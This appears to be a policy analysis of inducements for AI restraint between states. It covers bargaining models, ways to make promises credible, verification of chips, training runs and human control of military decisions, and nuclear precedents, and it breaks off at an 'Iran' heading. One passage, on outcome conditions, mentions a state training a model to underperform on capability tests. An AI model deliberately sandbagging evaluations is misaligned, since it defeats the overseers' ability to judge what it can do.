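Spaniel's target can start building as soon as the payments stop, but a state that pauses in an AI race might not be able to catch up later, because the leader may keep advancing. Stafford and Trager argue in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution* (2022), that regular payments fail for this reason. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer needs to pay the state behind it, and that state can foresee this and refuses the deal at the start. A single large payment also fails, because the recipient can take it and keep racing.

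Suppose the target in the example has one last chance to build. Building would bring it 72 (90 less the cost of 18). If it does not build, it gets nothing after this period because the sender has no more reason to pay. So it builds, and a larger payment today would not stop it, because it would keep that payment whether or not it built.

A small risk of losing the option also raises the concession required. If the target has a 10% chance each period of falling permanently out of the race, the concession must rise from 8 to about 16.9, more than the capability is worth per period. The sender might still agree because it would expect to pay for only about ten periods. If the chance is above one in nine, no concession is acceptable to both states.

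In *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War* (2019), Spaniel gives a similar explanation for why the Soviet Union built the bomb in 1949. The United States was too exhausted after the Second World War to threaten preventive war, but Moscow worried that it might do so later. A state that expects such a threat must build during the "window of opportunity" or lose its claim to concessions. A government that expects its position in the AI race to weaken would have the same reason to refuse payment now.

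Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries if the other state gives up one kind of technology. The shared knowledge keeps the lagging state close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to comply. In their model, this can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when early AI advances are valuable and the stakes of coming first are high, the lagging state must be close enough to compel the leader to make a deal. The leader would then have to preserve its rival's ability to threaten it, whereas American supporters of a chip ban want the opposite.

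### Why deals may come early or late

In Spaniel's basic model, the sender makes its offer at once. In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe instead find that a deal over a nuclear programme is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. At any stage, a deal is possible only if costly conflict would occur without it.

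A state that breaks an early deal faces only sanctions, while one that breaks a late deal faces immediate conflict. A late deal is therefore easier to enforce, but it must give the state more. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its programme. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against the record of nuclear deal-making and found support for them. An earlier model of theirs, included in Coe's dissertation, *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), suggests that some states invest in a programme as much for a better deal as for the weapons.

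The concession formula is another reason late deals cost more. A target that has already spent 9 of the necessary 18 has only 9 left to spend, so it needs a concession of 9 instead of 8. In the example, spending early to win a larger concession at best breaks even, because an extra 1 in every later period is worth exactly the 9 that the target spent. With AI, it could be profitable, because a commercial data centre earns revenue while bringing the state closer to a military capability. The state might therefore improve its bargaining position at no net cost.

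The sender also has to guess how close the target is to building. Spaniel's 2016 talk gives this as another reason why bargaining fails, since an uncertain sender may do best with an offer that carries some risk of the target building. Suppose the sender thinks the target's remaining cost is equally likely to be 18 or 9. An offer of 9 a period stops the target in either case and costs the sender 90 in today's terms. An offer of 8 costs 80 if the remaining cost is 18, but if it is 9, the target takes one payment and builds, which costs the sender 98. The lower offer costs 89 on average, so the sender makes it and accepts an even chance of failure. Estimates of Huawei's chip output differ widely, so Washington could easily face this kind of uncertainty about China.

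### What happens when copying becomes cheaper

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report published in August, Sytsma (2026) observes that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it at the frontier, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In his framework, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so more actors want to acquire it as the cost falls. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy does not change.

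Sytsma's framework is about keeping dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors and includes no payments to states. But the same fall in costs would make restraint more expensive to buy. Suppose three states value a capability at 10, 4 and 1.5 per period, and d is still 0.9. The table shows the smallest concession that would keep each state from building it.

| Cost to build | State that values it at 10 | State that values it at 4 | State that values it at 1.5 | Total per period |
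|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 4.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 14 |

When building costs 18, the third state would not build even without a payment. When the cost falls to 9, the sender has to pay that state too, and at 4.5 the first state demands more than the 9 that the sender was willing to pay. A sender could afford to keep paying for longer if it feared the capability more than the target valued it.

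These figures also mean that a fixed payment will eventually fail. A deal at 8 a period, signed when building costs 18, no longer holds once that cost halves. The parties would need to agree in advance on rising payments or renegotiate as costs fell, and each new negotiation would give the target a reason to understate its building costs.

Sytsma concludes that export controls and cloud access rules delay the spread of AI capabilities for a limited time. He recommends using this time to develop defences and to control the other inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, since these may remain scarce after the models have spread. A sender of inducements could follow the same advice and pay for restraint while it prepared its defences, so it would not have to promise payments forever. But a target that knew when the payments would end would have a reason to build the capability before then.

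### Ways to secure the promise

Paying in instalments limits what the target can take before it breaks the deal. In the example with k = 18, annual payments of 8 are enough to keep the target in the deal. If the sender instead pays four years' worth in advance, about 27.5 in today's terms, the target can take the money and build, which brings it 99.5 in total compared with 80 if it keeps the deal. For a four-year advance to work, the sender would have to pay the equivalent of about 11 a year, which is more than it would lose if the target built the capability. Instalments suit rented compute and tariff cuts better than chips, which the target keeps. However, they do not stop the sender from withholding the next payment.

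Escrow deals with that weakness by placing the benefit with a third party, which releases it only once the target has met the condition. The sender therefore cannot keep the money after the target has complied. But somebody still has to decide whether the target has complied, and the country where the account is held could freeze it under pressure. Escrow works better for money than for chips, which lose value in storage as newer models come out. It also protects only what the sender has deposited, so a deposit covering one year of restraint gives the target no assurance about the following year.

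With automatic reimposition, often called snapback, earlier restrictions return after a breach unless the parties agree to keep them off. The sender can punish the target without assembling a new majority or coalition, so the target has less hope of getting away with cheating. However, a sender could invent a breach to escape its promise. Requiring an independent finding first makes the target safer but gives it more time to race. Snapback also does not affect chips already delivered.

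A government can write the benefit into law. The Commerce Department can change a licensing rule without a vote in Congress, so a statute guaranteeing the licences would be harder for the next president to undo. A treaty would be harder to obtain than a statute, since two-thirds of the Senate must consent. If Congress does pass such a law, it will probably insist on national security exceptions, which a president could use to withdraw the benefit. A later Congress could also repeal the law. But if the law has no exceptions, the sender may be unable to withhold the benefit from a target that cheats.

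Other states can guarantee the deal by promising to compensate the target if the sender stops providing the benefit, or to join in punishing the target if it races. A guarantor that promises compensation must own something that can replace the missing benefit. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, make chip-making tools but would be reluctant to supply China against American wishes. Guarantors also face the same temptation as the sender to break their promises. In 1994, Ukraine pledged to give up the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile in return for security "assurances" from Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (Hague Centre for Strategic Studies [HCSS], 2025), but Russia later invaded it.

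### Elections, ministries and companies

A promise can fail even when the government that made it meant to keep it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a new government will take office and stop paying, and that the target could still build if this happened. The concession in the example must then rise from 8 to about 8.9 to cover the risk. If the annual chance is above one in nine, the required concession exceeds the 9 that the sender will pay. A one-in-nine chance each year is about 38% over a four-year presidential term, and a target could reasonably expect a higher chance of reversal if the opposition party had campaigned against the deal.

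Even without an election, a government may break a promise because its ministries disagree. A trade ministry may negotiate for market access while a defence ministry wants tighter chip controls, and the target has to guess which will prevail. The tightening of chip rules just before the Shenzhen summit would have given a Chinese negotiator reason to doubt an American promise on chips, whatever Trump said there. American negotiators have a similar problem with China, where officials and companies reportedly disagreed about buying the H200. A leader can reduce the doubt by making all the ministries sign the offer, but this takes time and gives each ministry a chance to block it.

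A chip company that earns money from an inducement will press its government to deliver, which makes the promise more believable. But it will also oppose stopping the sales after a breach, which makes cheating look safer. The American government now has a similar interest, because it would lose its share of H200 sales revenue if it cut China off. AI developers that compete with Chinese companies have the opposite interest, and may lobby to end the sales even if China keeps its word. A target that sees both lobbying campaigns may conclude that its own restraint won't affect whether the chips keep coming, and so have little reason to hold back.

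## Choosing a condition that can be checked

A sender that pays for restraint must be able to tell whether the target is cheating, and how well it can do so depends on the condition it sets. The condition can cover inputs (how many chips the target has and where they are), activities (how large a model it trains, or which tests it runs before release), military use (whether a person decides to use force), or outcomes (whether its AI systems have a dangerous capability). The sender usually cares most about outcomes, but a condition on chips is the easiest to check. A target that accepts a condition on chips can still do anything the condition doesn't cover.

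### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a target receives a benefit worth 10 and loses all of it if the sender detects a violation. The violation is worth 4 to the target whether or not the sender detects it. A target that complies gets 10, while one that cheats can expect 4 + 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of detection. Complying is better only if p is above 40%. A larger benefit can make up for weak inspection. If the benefit is worth 20, p needs to exceed only 20%, but if it is worth 5, p must exceed 80%.

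Delay in detecting cheating raises these figures. Suppose the benefit arrives in ten monthly instalments of 1, and the target cheats from the start. It keeps every instalment it receives before the sender finds out and stops paying.

| Months before payment stops | Value the target still stands to lose | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 80% |
| 6 or more | 4 or less | impossible |

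After six months, even certain detection cannot deter the target, because the instalments it would lose are worth no more than the violation. The table also assumes that the violation has a fixed value of 4, although a secret training run may be worth more the longer it continues.

False alarms have a similar effect. If a target that complies still has a 15% chance of losing the benefit, complying is worth only 8.5, and the chance of detection must exceed 55% to deter cheating. A more suspicious inspector therefore improves deterrence only if the chance of catching a cheat rises by more than the chance of wrongly penalizing a target that complies.

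*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to an agreement between two rival states to pause AI development. In an illustrative version of the model, a state gets a payoff of 2.5 for complying. If it secretly advances, it gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't catch it in time and 1 if its rival does. A detection probability of about 32% is then enough to deter cheating. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time, so a government that could not survive one successful breach would want much better inspection.

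The time available for detection also shrinks as the pause continues. In Gan's model, both sides keep adding compute during the pause, so a state that cheats later can advance faster. The state that is behind needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months after two. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a violation is therefore fast enough at first but too slow a year later. On Gan's figures, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth after about 19 months, or after about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Gan assumed the national payoffs rather than estimating them, so the direction of change is more informative than the dates.

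### Counting and locating chips

A condition on inputs might limit the number of AI chips a country holds, or require that the chips it buys stay at a named data centre. The basic tool for checking this would be a registry listing each chip's serial number, owner and declared location. None existed in 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS set one up. BIS could then pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had already smuggled the chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline.

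New chips would be fairly easy to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, that three firms make the memory those chips need, and that TSMC does most of the final packaging. Chips already in use would be harder to register. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but located the facilities that house only 15% of them. Epoch used public sources and looked for large sites, so a government with spies and subpoenas could find more.

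Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. If those chips needed as much power as H100s, their owners could have kept each site below 10 megawatts by dividing the chips evenly among 15 sites.

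Location checks can track a chip after its sale. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the owner may have sent it by a roundabout route. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a cheat could also use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take over the server that does the timing. The check does not work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

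A rudimentary location check has worked on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, very little compared with the value of the chips. In March 2026, a US House of Representatives committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips.

On-site inspection is the most established method. Inspectors visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with the records and confirm that the machines work. The last step matters because serial numbers can be copied. In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server company Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers after shipping the real servers to China.

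Even an honest inspection covers only the site inspectors visit. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because it concentrated on individual facilities. The agency later began using a wider range of information about each country. A sender that pays for AI restraint would likewise need to look for chips the target had not declared.

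Counting chips reveals less than the other kinds of inspection, but inspectors still learn how much compute a rival has, and a list of its data centres could help an enemy choose targets for sabotage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that checks built into chips could report only a general location, which would reduce this danger. An exporter may be able to make inspection a condition of sale, but no American seller has that power over chips that China makes for itself.

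### Checking training runs and tests

Counting chips does not show how they are used. A condition on activities could cap the computing used to train any one model, as a proposed treaty limiting AI training would, or require particular tests before release. Compliance with such a condition is much harder to check. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but inspecting chips after a forbidden training run would not reveal it because, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, computations leave no physical trace.

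One approach is to check how a data centre's chip-hours were used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its owner declares jobs that used 7 million, and inspectors confirm them by rerunning a sample and comparing the results. If a forbidden training run needs 5 million chip-hours, the 200,000 left unexplained are too few to complete it. But 25 such data centres could pool their unexplained hours and complete the run. Scher and Thiergart regard training spread over many sites as a serious problem for this reason, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

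They also describe a physical limit that requires no access to a company's code. Inspectors would restrict the data that can pass between small groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little to train a large model across the groups. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would have to be on site to check that nobody added a cable.

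If the condition is testing before release, the sender needs to know that the target tested the same model it released and that the results are genuine. A developer could submit a safer version, or prepare a model for the questions it expected. The sender could prevent such preparation by keeping the questions secret, but the developer will also want to keep the model secret. Rerunning training jobs raises the same problem of secrecy, since it may require the code and data that give a company its lead.

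Privacy-preserving verification is meant to let each side keep its secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains one version. While a developer's computers work, they produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that commit the developer to the data without revealing them. Later, in a data centre that both states guard, the developer supplies the data and a program confirms that they match the codes. The program then checks whether the data comply with the agreed rule and reports only the result, such as whether a training run stayed below the cap. Both states can read the program beforehand to make sure it reports nothing else.

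Parts of this already work. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a check in which several organisations kept their data private from one another. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial AI, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. A system that could protect state secrets would take a few more years to develop.

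People can also report violations that technology misses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check large-scale AI work. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so a secret project with twenty trusted engineers might escape all three.

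### Keeping humans in control of military decisions

A sender might care more about whether a rival lets AI start a war than about how it trains AI. The United States and China reached an understanding on this at Shenzhen in November 2026, but its public terms are too vague to serve as a condition for payment.

Bessent described it in three ways in one interview. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no major operation should be "launched" without a person. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target during a battle, while the last might cover only the order to begin it.

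According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account is more general. Citing the state news agency Xinhua, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, but its passage on AI does not mention military decisions. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The public evidence for a specifically military commitment therefore comes mostly from Bessent's interview.

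Neither government has published a way to check it. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that the two governments have yet to decide what counts as a major action and how much a person must do. Without those definitions, an armed force could claim to comply by having an officer approve every machine recommendation within two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

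A missile launched by a machine looks the same from outside as one launched by an officer. To tell them apart, a rival would need defectors, intercepted messages or an inspection of the command system. Few governments would allow an inspection, because it would reveal how quickly their forces can respond and where their weak points are. The two sides could use Harack's cryptographic commitments to keep a secret log of each approval that can't be altered later, and open it only after a disputed attack. The log might prove that somebody approved the attack, but not that the person had time to think.

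In the earlier example, a 5% chance of detection would require a benefit worth more than 80 to deter a violation worth 4. Paying that much for the understanding as it stands would be hard to justify. The two governments may still keep to it, because neither wants a machine to start a war between them. They could make it easier to check by listing the decisions it covers, as the 2024 Lima understanding does with the use of nuclear weapons.

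### Promising that no system will be dangerous

Under a condition on outcomes, the sender would pay the target as long as none of the target's AI systems could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. This condition is closest to what the sender wants, and it leaves the target free to choose how to comply. Independent evaluators would have to test the models to judge what they could do.

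The available tests are not good enough to verify a condition on what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. If an evaluator fails to get dangerous help from a model, the model may be unable to provide it, or the evaluator may just have prompted it badly. A target state could also train a model to do poorly in tests, or hide its most capable model. Testing can itself be risky, because a rival learns what the model can do and tests about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge.

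A state might break such a promise by accident, because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly during training. It would then have to choose between reporting the discovery and keeping the benefit. This gives the state a reason to test less, when the sender wants it to test more. Paying a state to run agreed tests and report the results, good or bad, avoids this problem.

Conditions that are easier to check have the opposite weakness. Baker and colleagues warn that a government can prove a model used less than a certain amount of computing without proving the model is safe. Because reproducing a given capability takes less computing over time, a fixed cap allows more dangerous models each year. If the parties lower the cap to keep up, inspectors must find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification fails first at finding hidden chips.

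### What could start before the technology is ready

Sceptics can argue that reliable checks will come too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments can already enforce domestic rules with existing tools, such as reports from cloud companies, but that the tools for a treaty between rivals are still in early research. It cites an estimate that checks built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Work begun in late 2026 would then finish between 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries may make advanced chips, which would make it harder to require the same checks in every chip.

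Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but argue that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Avellar and Grunewald think the methods they recommend for chip exports could be in place in about a year. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a simpler check for cases where inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, in which the owner switches the chips off and inspectors make sure they stay off.

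This reply is good for conditions on inputs but weaker for other conditions. An agreement could start with declared chips at inspected sites, but cameras will not show whether a model is dangerous or whether an officer really made a decision. Coarse conditions also burden the target more. Switching off a data centre stops medical research along with forbidden training, and inspectors learn more by walking through a building than from a program that reports only "yes" or "no". Scher and Thiergart assume that governments badly want an agreement. If the target does not, it may refuse the visits.

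A sender that starts early must also pay more, because its inspectors will miss more violations. If they catch half of all violations immediately, the benefit must be worth more than 8 to deter a violation worth 4. If better technology raises the detection rate to 80%, a benefit just above 5 is enough. The sender would then be tempted to cut the payment, and a target that expected this would have little reason to help the inspectors improve.

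## What nuclear bargains show

Governments have far more experience paying for nuclear restraint than for AI restraint. Since the 1970s they have offered or withheld reactor loans, fuel oil, aid and access to oil markets to keep other states from building nuclear weapons. A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates from used reactor fuel, or highly enriched uranium. Most of these bargains therefore concerned a few large facilities that could make either material.

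### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korean President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. Burr (2017) reports in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* that a major cause was the United States' decision in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops in the country. By late 1974 Seoul was negotiating to buy a small French reprocessing plant. An American official later calculated that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three early bombs.

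Washington wanted Seoul to cancel the plant and threatened to withhold a loan that Seoul was already expecting. The US Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, was to lend $132 million for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built reactor, with another $117 million in credits and guarantees. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive proposed telling Seoul that it would lose the whole $249 million if it bought the plant. American diplomats were also to say that Congress might reject the loan anyway, according to a cable in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. This made the threat more credible because it no longer depended only on the administration's willingness to carry it out.

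Canada was also offering to sell South Korea a reactor. In January 1975 it said it would reconsider the sale unless Seoul ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Seoul ratified the treaty that spring but did not formally suspend its weapons programme until December 1976, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). Its ministers had accepted Canada's condition partly to buy two heavy-water reactors. Plutonium is relatively easy to divert from reactors of this type, so the purchase could have helped South Korea build the weapons that the treaty prohibited.

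The dispute over the plant itself took longer to settle. *The Failed Plan* (Han, 2023) traces the negotiations through American documents. Seoul refused to cancel the plant in October 1975, and it promised nothing in December when the American ambassador warned that the loan was at risk. But South Korean engineers then showed interest in technical help, and on 26 December Park postponed the French contract for six months. In January American experts offered help with reactor design, fuel manufacture and safety if Seoul cancelled the plant. Three days later Canada signed its own sale, which it had delayed.

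The suppliers had to act together for this to work. Canada and the United States competed to sell reactors, and Canadian officials worried about how their parliament would react if they signed while Washington was withholding its loan. France was easier to satisfy. In July 1975, White House staff members Jan Lodal and David Elliott reported to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that France would accept cancellation if someone repaid its company's costs of about $4 million (*Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council*). They were pessimistic about the longer term because South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb.

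Historians disagree about what changed Park's mind. Han credits the offer of civilian nuclear cooperation and argues that scholars who credit American military support, such as Lyong Choi and Alexander Lanoszka, show only that the support and the cancellation came at about the same time. The same objection applies to his own account, since Park gave way after a threat, a Canadian delay and an offer had all come within weeks. The alliance was also part of the bargaining. In August 1975 US defense secretary James Schlesinger told Park that seeking nuclear weapons was the only thing that could undermine the two countries' relationship. The loan and technical help gave Seoul a reason to settle, but nobody can tell whether they would have been enough without American troops in the country.

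Taiwan yielded more often and broke more promises. In September 1976 its government told Washington it would stop all reprocessing, but within months its Institute for Nuclear Energy Research was in touch with a Dutch firm about the technology. An inspector then found an unmonitored exit from the fuel pond of Taiwan's research reactor. According to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), the Carter administration demanded in March 1977 that Taiwan suspend operation of the reactor, hand over its plutonium and end any work that could lead to weapons material. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed in April.

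American teams came back to check, and in 1978 they found signs of secret enrichment research. Chiang complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but gave a broader promise. Ten years later the institute's deputy director disappeared from Taiwan, apparently because he had been working for the CIA. American officials then found a laboratory for handling radioactive fuel, which violated the earlier understandings. Taiwan had to dismantle the laboratory and shut the reactor permanently.

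Taiwan's economic stake was its civilian nuclear power programme, which needed American reactors, fuel and export licences. A 1978 law strengthened the threat of a cutoff by letting the president suspend nuclear exports to a state that broke its agreements. But Taiwan also relied on the United States for protection against China. Burr attributes Washington's ability to send in inspectors to its role as Taiwan's protector, a role that a mere supplier of reactor fuel would not have had.

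### Pakistan

In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter ended American economic and military aid to Pakistan, then worth $85 million, because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta. The law allowed him to continue aid on security grounds if he had reliable assurances that Pakistan would not build a bomb. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter used this exception and offered $400 million. General Zia ul-Haq, Pakistan's ruler, called the sum "peanuts" and refused. He got more in 1981, when President Ronald Reagan gave him a six-year package worth $3.2 billion, as *The Pakistan Aid Dilemma* recounts (Cookman and French, 2011).

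Washington still attached nuclear conditions to its aid. In 1982 Reagan told Zia that aid would end if Pakistan assembled or tested a device, passed on the technology, violated international safeguards or reprocessed fuel outside them. In September 1984 he wrote to Zia that enriching uranium above 5%, the level suitable for power reactors, would have the same significance as those acts. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms control agency, wanted the letter to threaten an end to aid and warned that vaguer language would mislead Zia. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) shows that Reagan left the threat out and that the ambassador's talking points mentioned no penalty either. Zia's reply did not mention the 5% limit.

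According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Secretary of State George Shultz reported "overwhelming evidence" in 1982 that Pakistan's president, Zia, was breaking his assurances about the nuclear program, and the arms control director, Kenneth Adelman, wrote in 1986 that Zia had "lied to us again". Better inspection would have made little difference, because Washington already knew about the violations and did not want to act on them when it needed Pakistan's help to get weapons to Afghan fighters.

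In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler amendment, which made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Presidents certified this until George H.W. Bush declined in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. His refusal halted about $570 million in aid and the delivery of 28 fighter jets that Pakistan had already paid for. Washington did not agree to refund most of the payment until 1998.

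Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, weeks after India did. The sanctions that followed were severe on paper, but Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat, and by October Congress had let the president waive most of them. President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions in September 2001, when Washington again needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan. For more than twenty years, the United States had imposed and lifted nuclear penalties on Pakistan as American strategic needs changed. Pakistan's leaders could reasonably conclude that they would lose some aid for some time if they built the bomb. They also remembered the undelivered jets as proof that Washington was unreliable, so this history weakened both American threats and American promises.

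### North Korea's 1994 freeze

By 1994 North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors under construction. In the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva that October, it promised to freeze and eventually dismantle all of them. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and a target date of 2003. It is harder to obtain weapons material from reactors of this type. Until the first one was running, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments also agreed to reduce trade barriers and move towards normal diplomatic relations.

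The agreement used instalments well. Oil arrived each year and could be stopped, while the reactors, the largest reward, were due at the end. North Korea had to account for the plutonium it had already made before it received the reactors' key nuclear components. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the frozen facilities, and American technicians helped seal about 8,000 used fuel rods in containers.

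This part of the bargain held for eight years. In November 2002 the CIA estimated that the two larger reactors, once complete, would produce about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for some 30 bombs. North Korea never finished them. The oil and the promised reactors secured this delay without an American alliance, though North Korea may also have feared the military strike that Washington had considered in 1994.

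Both sides then fell short of their commitments. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress weeks after its signing, oil shipments often came late, and Washington did not substantially ease trade sanctions until 2000. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was acquiring uranium enrichment technology with Pakistani help. The Agreed Framework explicitly froze the plutonium facilities but covered enrichment only indirectly, through North Korea's promise to implement an earlier agreement with South Korea. Inspectors at Yongbyon could not have seen enrichment equipment elsewhere.

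American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Stopping the oil punished the breach as designed, but it also removed North Korea's reason to keep the plutonium frozen, and the country still had the sealed fuel rods to use.

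### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, although Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. In the Trilateral Statement of January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send every warhead to Russia. Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium with fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to deliver at least 200 warheads and receive fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantlement.

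Ukraine's exchange of warheads for Russian fuel was unusually simple to check, because each side could count what it received. Both sides delivered in stages, so neither had to trust the other with the whole exchange. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

Ukraine had also asked for protection, and received the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to respect its borders, not to attack it and not to use economic coercion against it. If a state broke these promises, the memorandum required little more than consultations, and an appeal to the UN Security Council in the event of nuclear aggression. Russia held up Ukrainian exports in 2013, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

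The economic exchange therefore worked, but the security promise failed. Ukraine got about a third of its electricity from nuclear power, so the fuel was valuable to it. In return, it gave up warheads that it could not readily use or easily maintain, so the deal is not evidence that fuel and a few hundred million dollars could persuade a state to give up a working deterrent. Once the warheads were gone, Ukraine had nothing to withhold when Russia broke its word, whereas North Korea could restart its reactor.

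### Libya

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with the United States and the United Kingdom, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. He had bought centrifuges, the machines used to enrich uranium, from a Pakistani smuggling network, but was far from making a bomb. Libya let in American, British and IAEA experts, and in January 2004 aircraft took about 25 tonnes of sensitive equipment to the United States. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions that year and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

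In a related settlement, Libya had agreed to pay up to $10 million to the family of each victim of the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. It would pay $4 million when UN sanctions ended, another $4 million when American sanctions ended and the last $2 million when it came off the terrorism list. This gave the families a reason to support lifting the sanctions, so Libya did not have to rely only on American goodwill.

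The talks began just as the United States was invading Iraq, and supporters of the war credited it with frightening Gaddafi. But Libya had offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, when it was trying to end its isolation. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) that force and sanctions mattered, but that the deal also required Washington to make clear that it wanted Libya to change its policy, not its regime.

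That assurance did not last. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. NATO intervened because of his violence against the uprising, not because of the nuclear deal, whose economic terms Washington had kept. But North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the bargain had been a way of disarming Libya before invading it. A government offered a similar deal would have to consider what could happen to it after it gave up its programme, and trade concessions do not resolve that concern.

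### Iran

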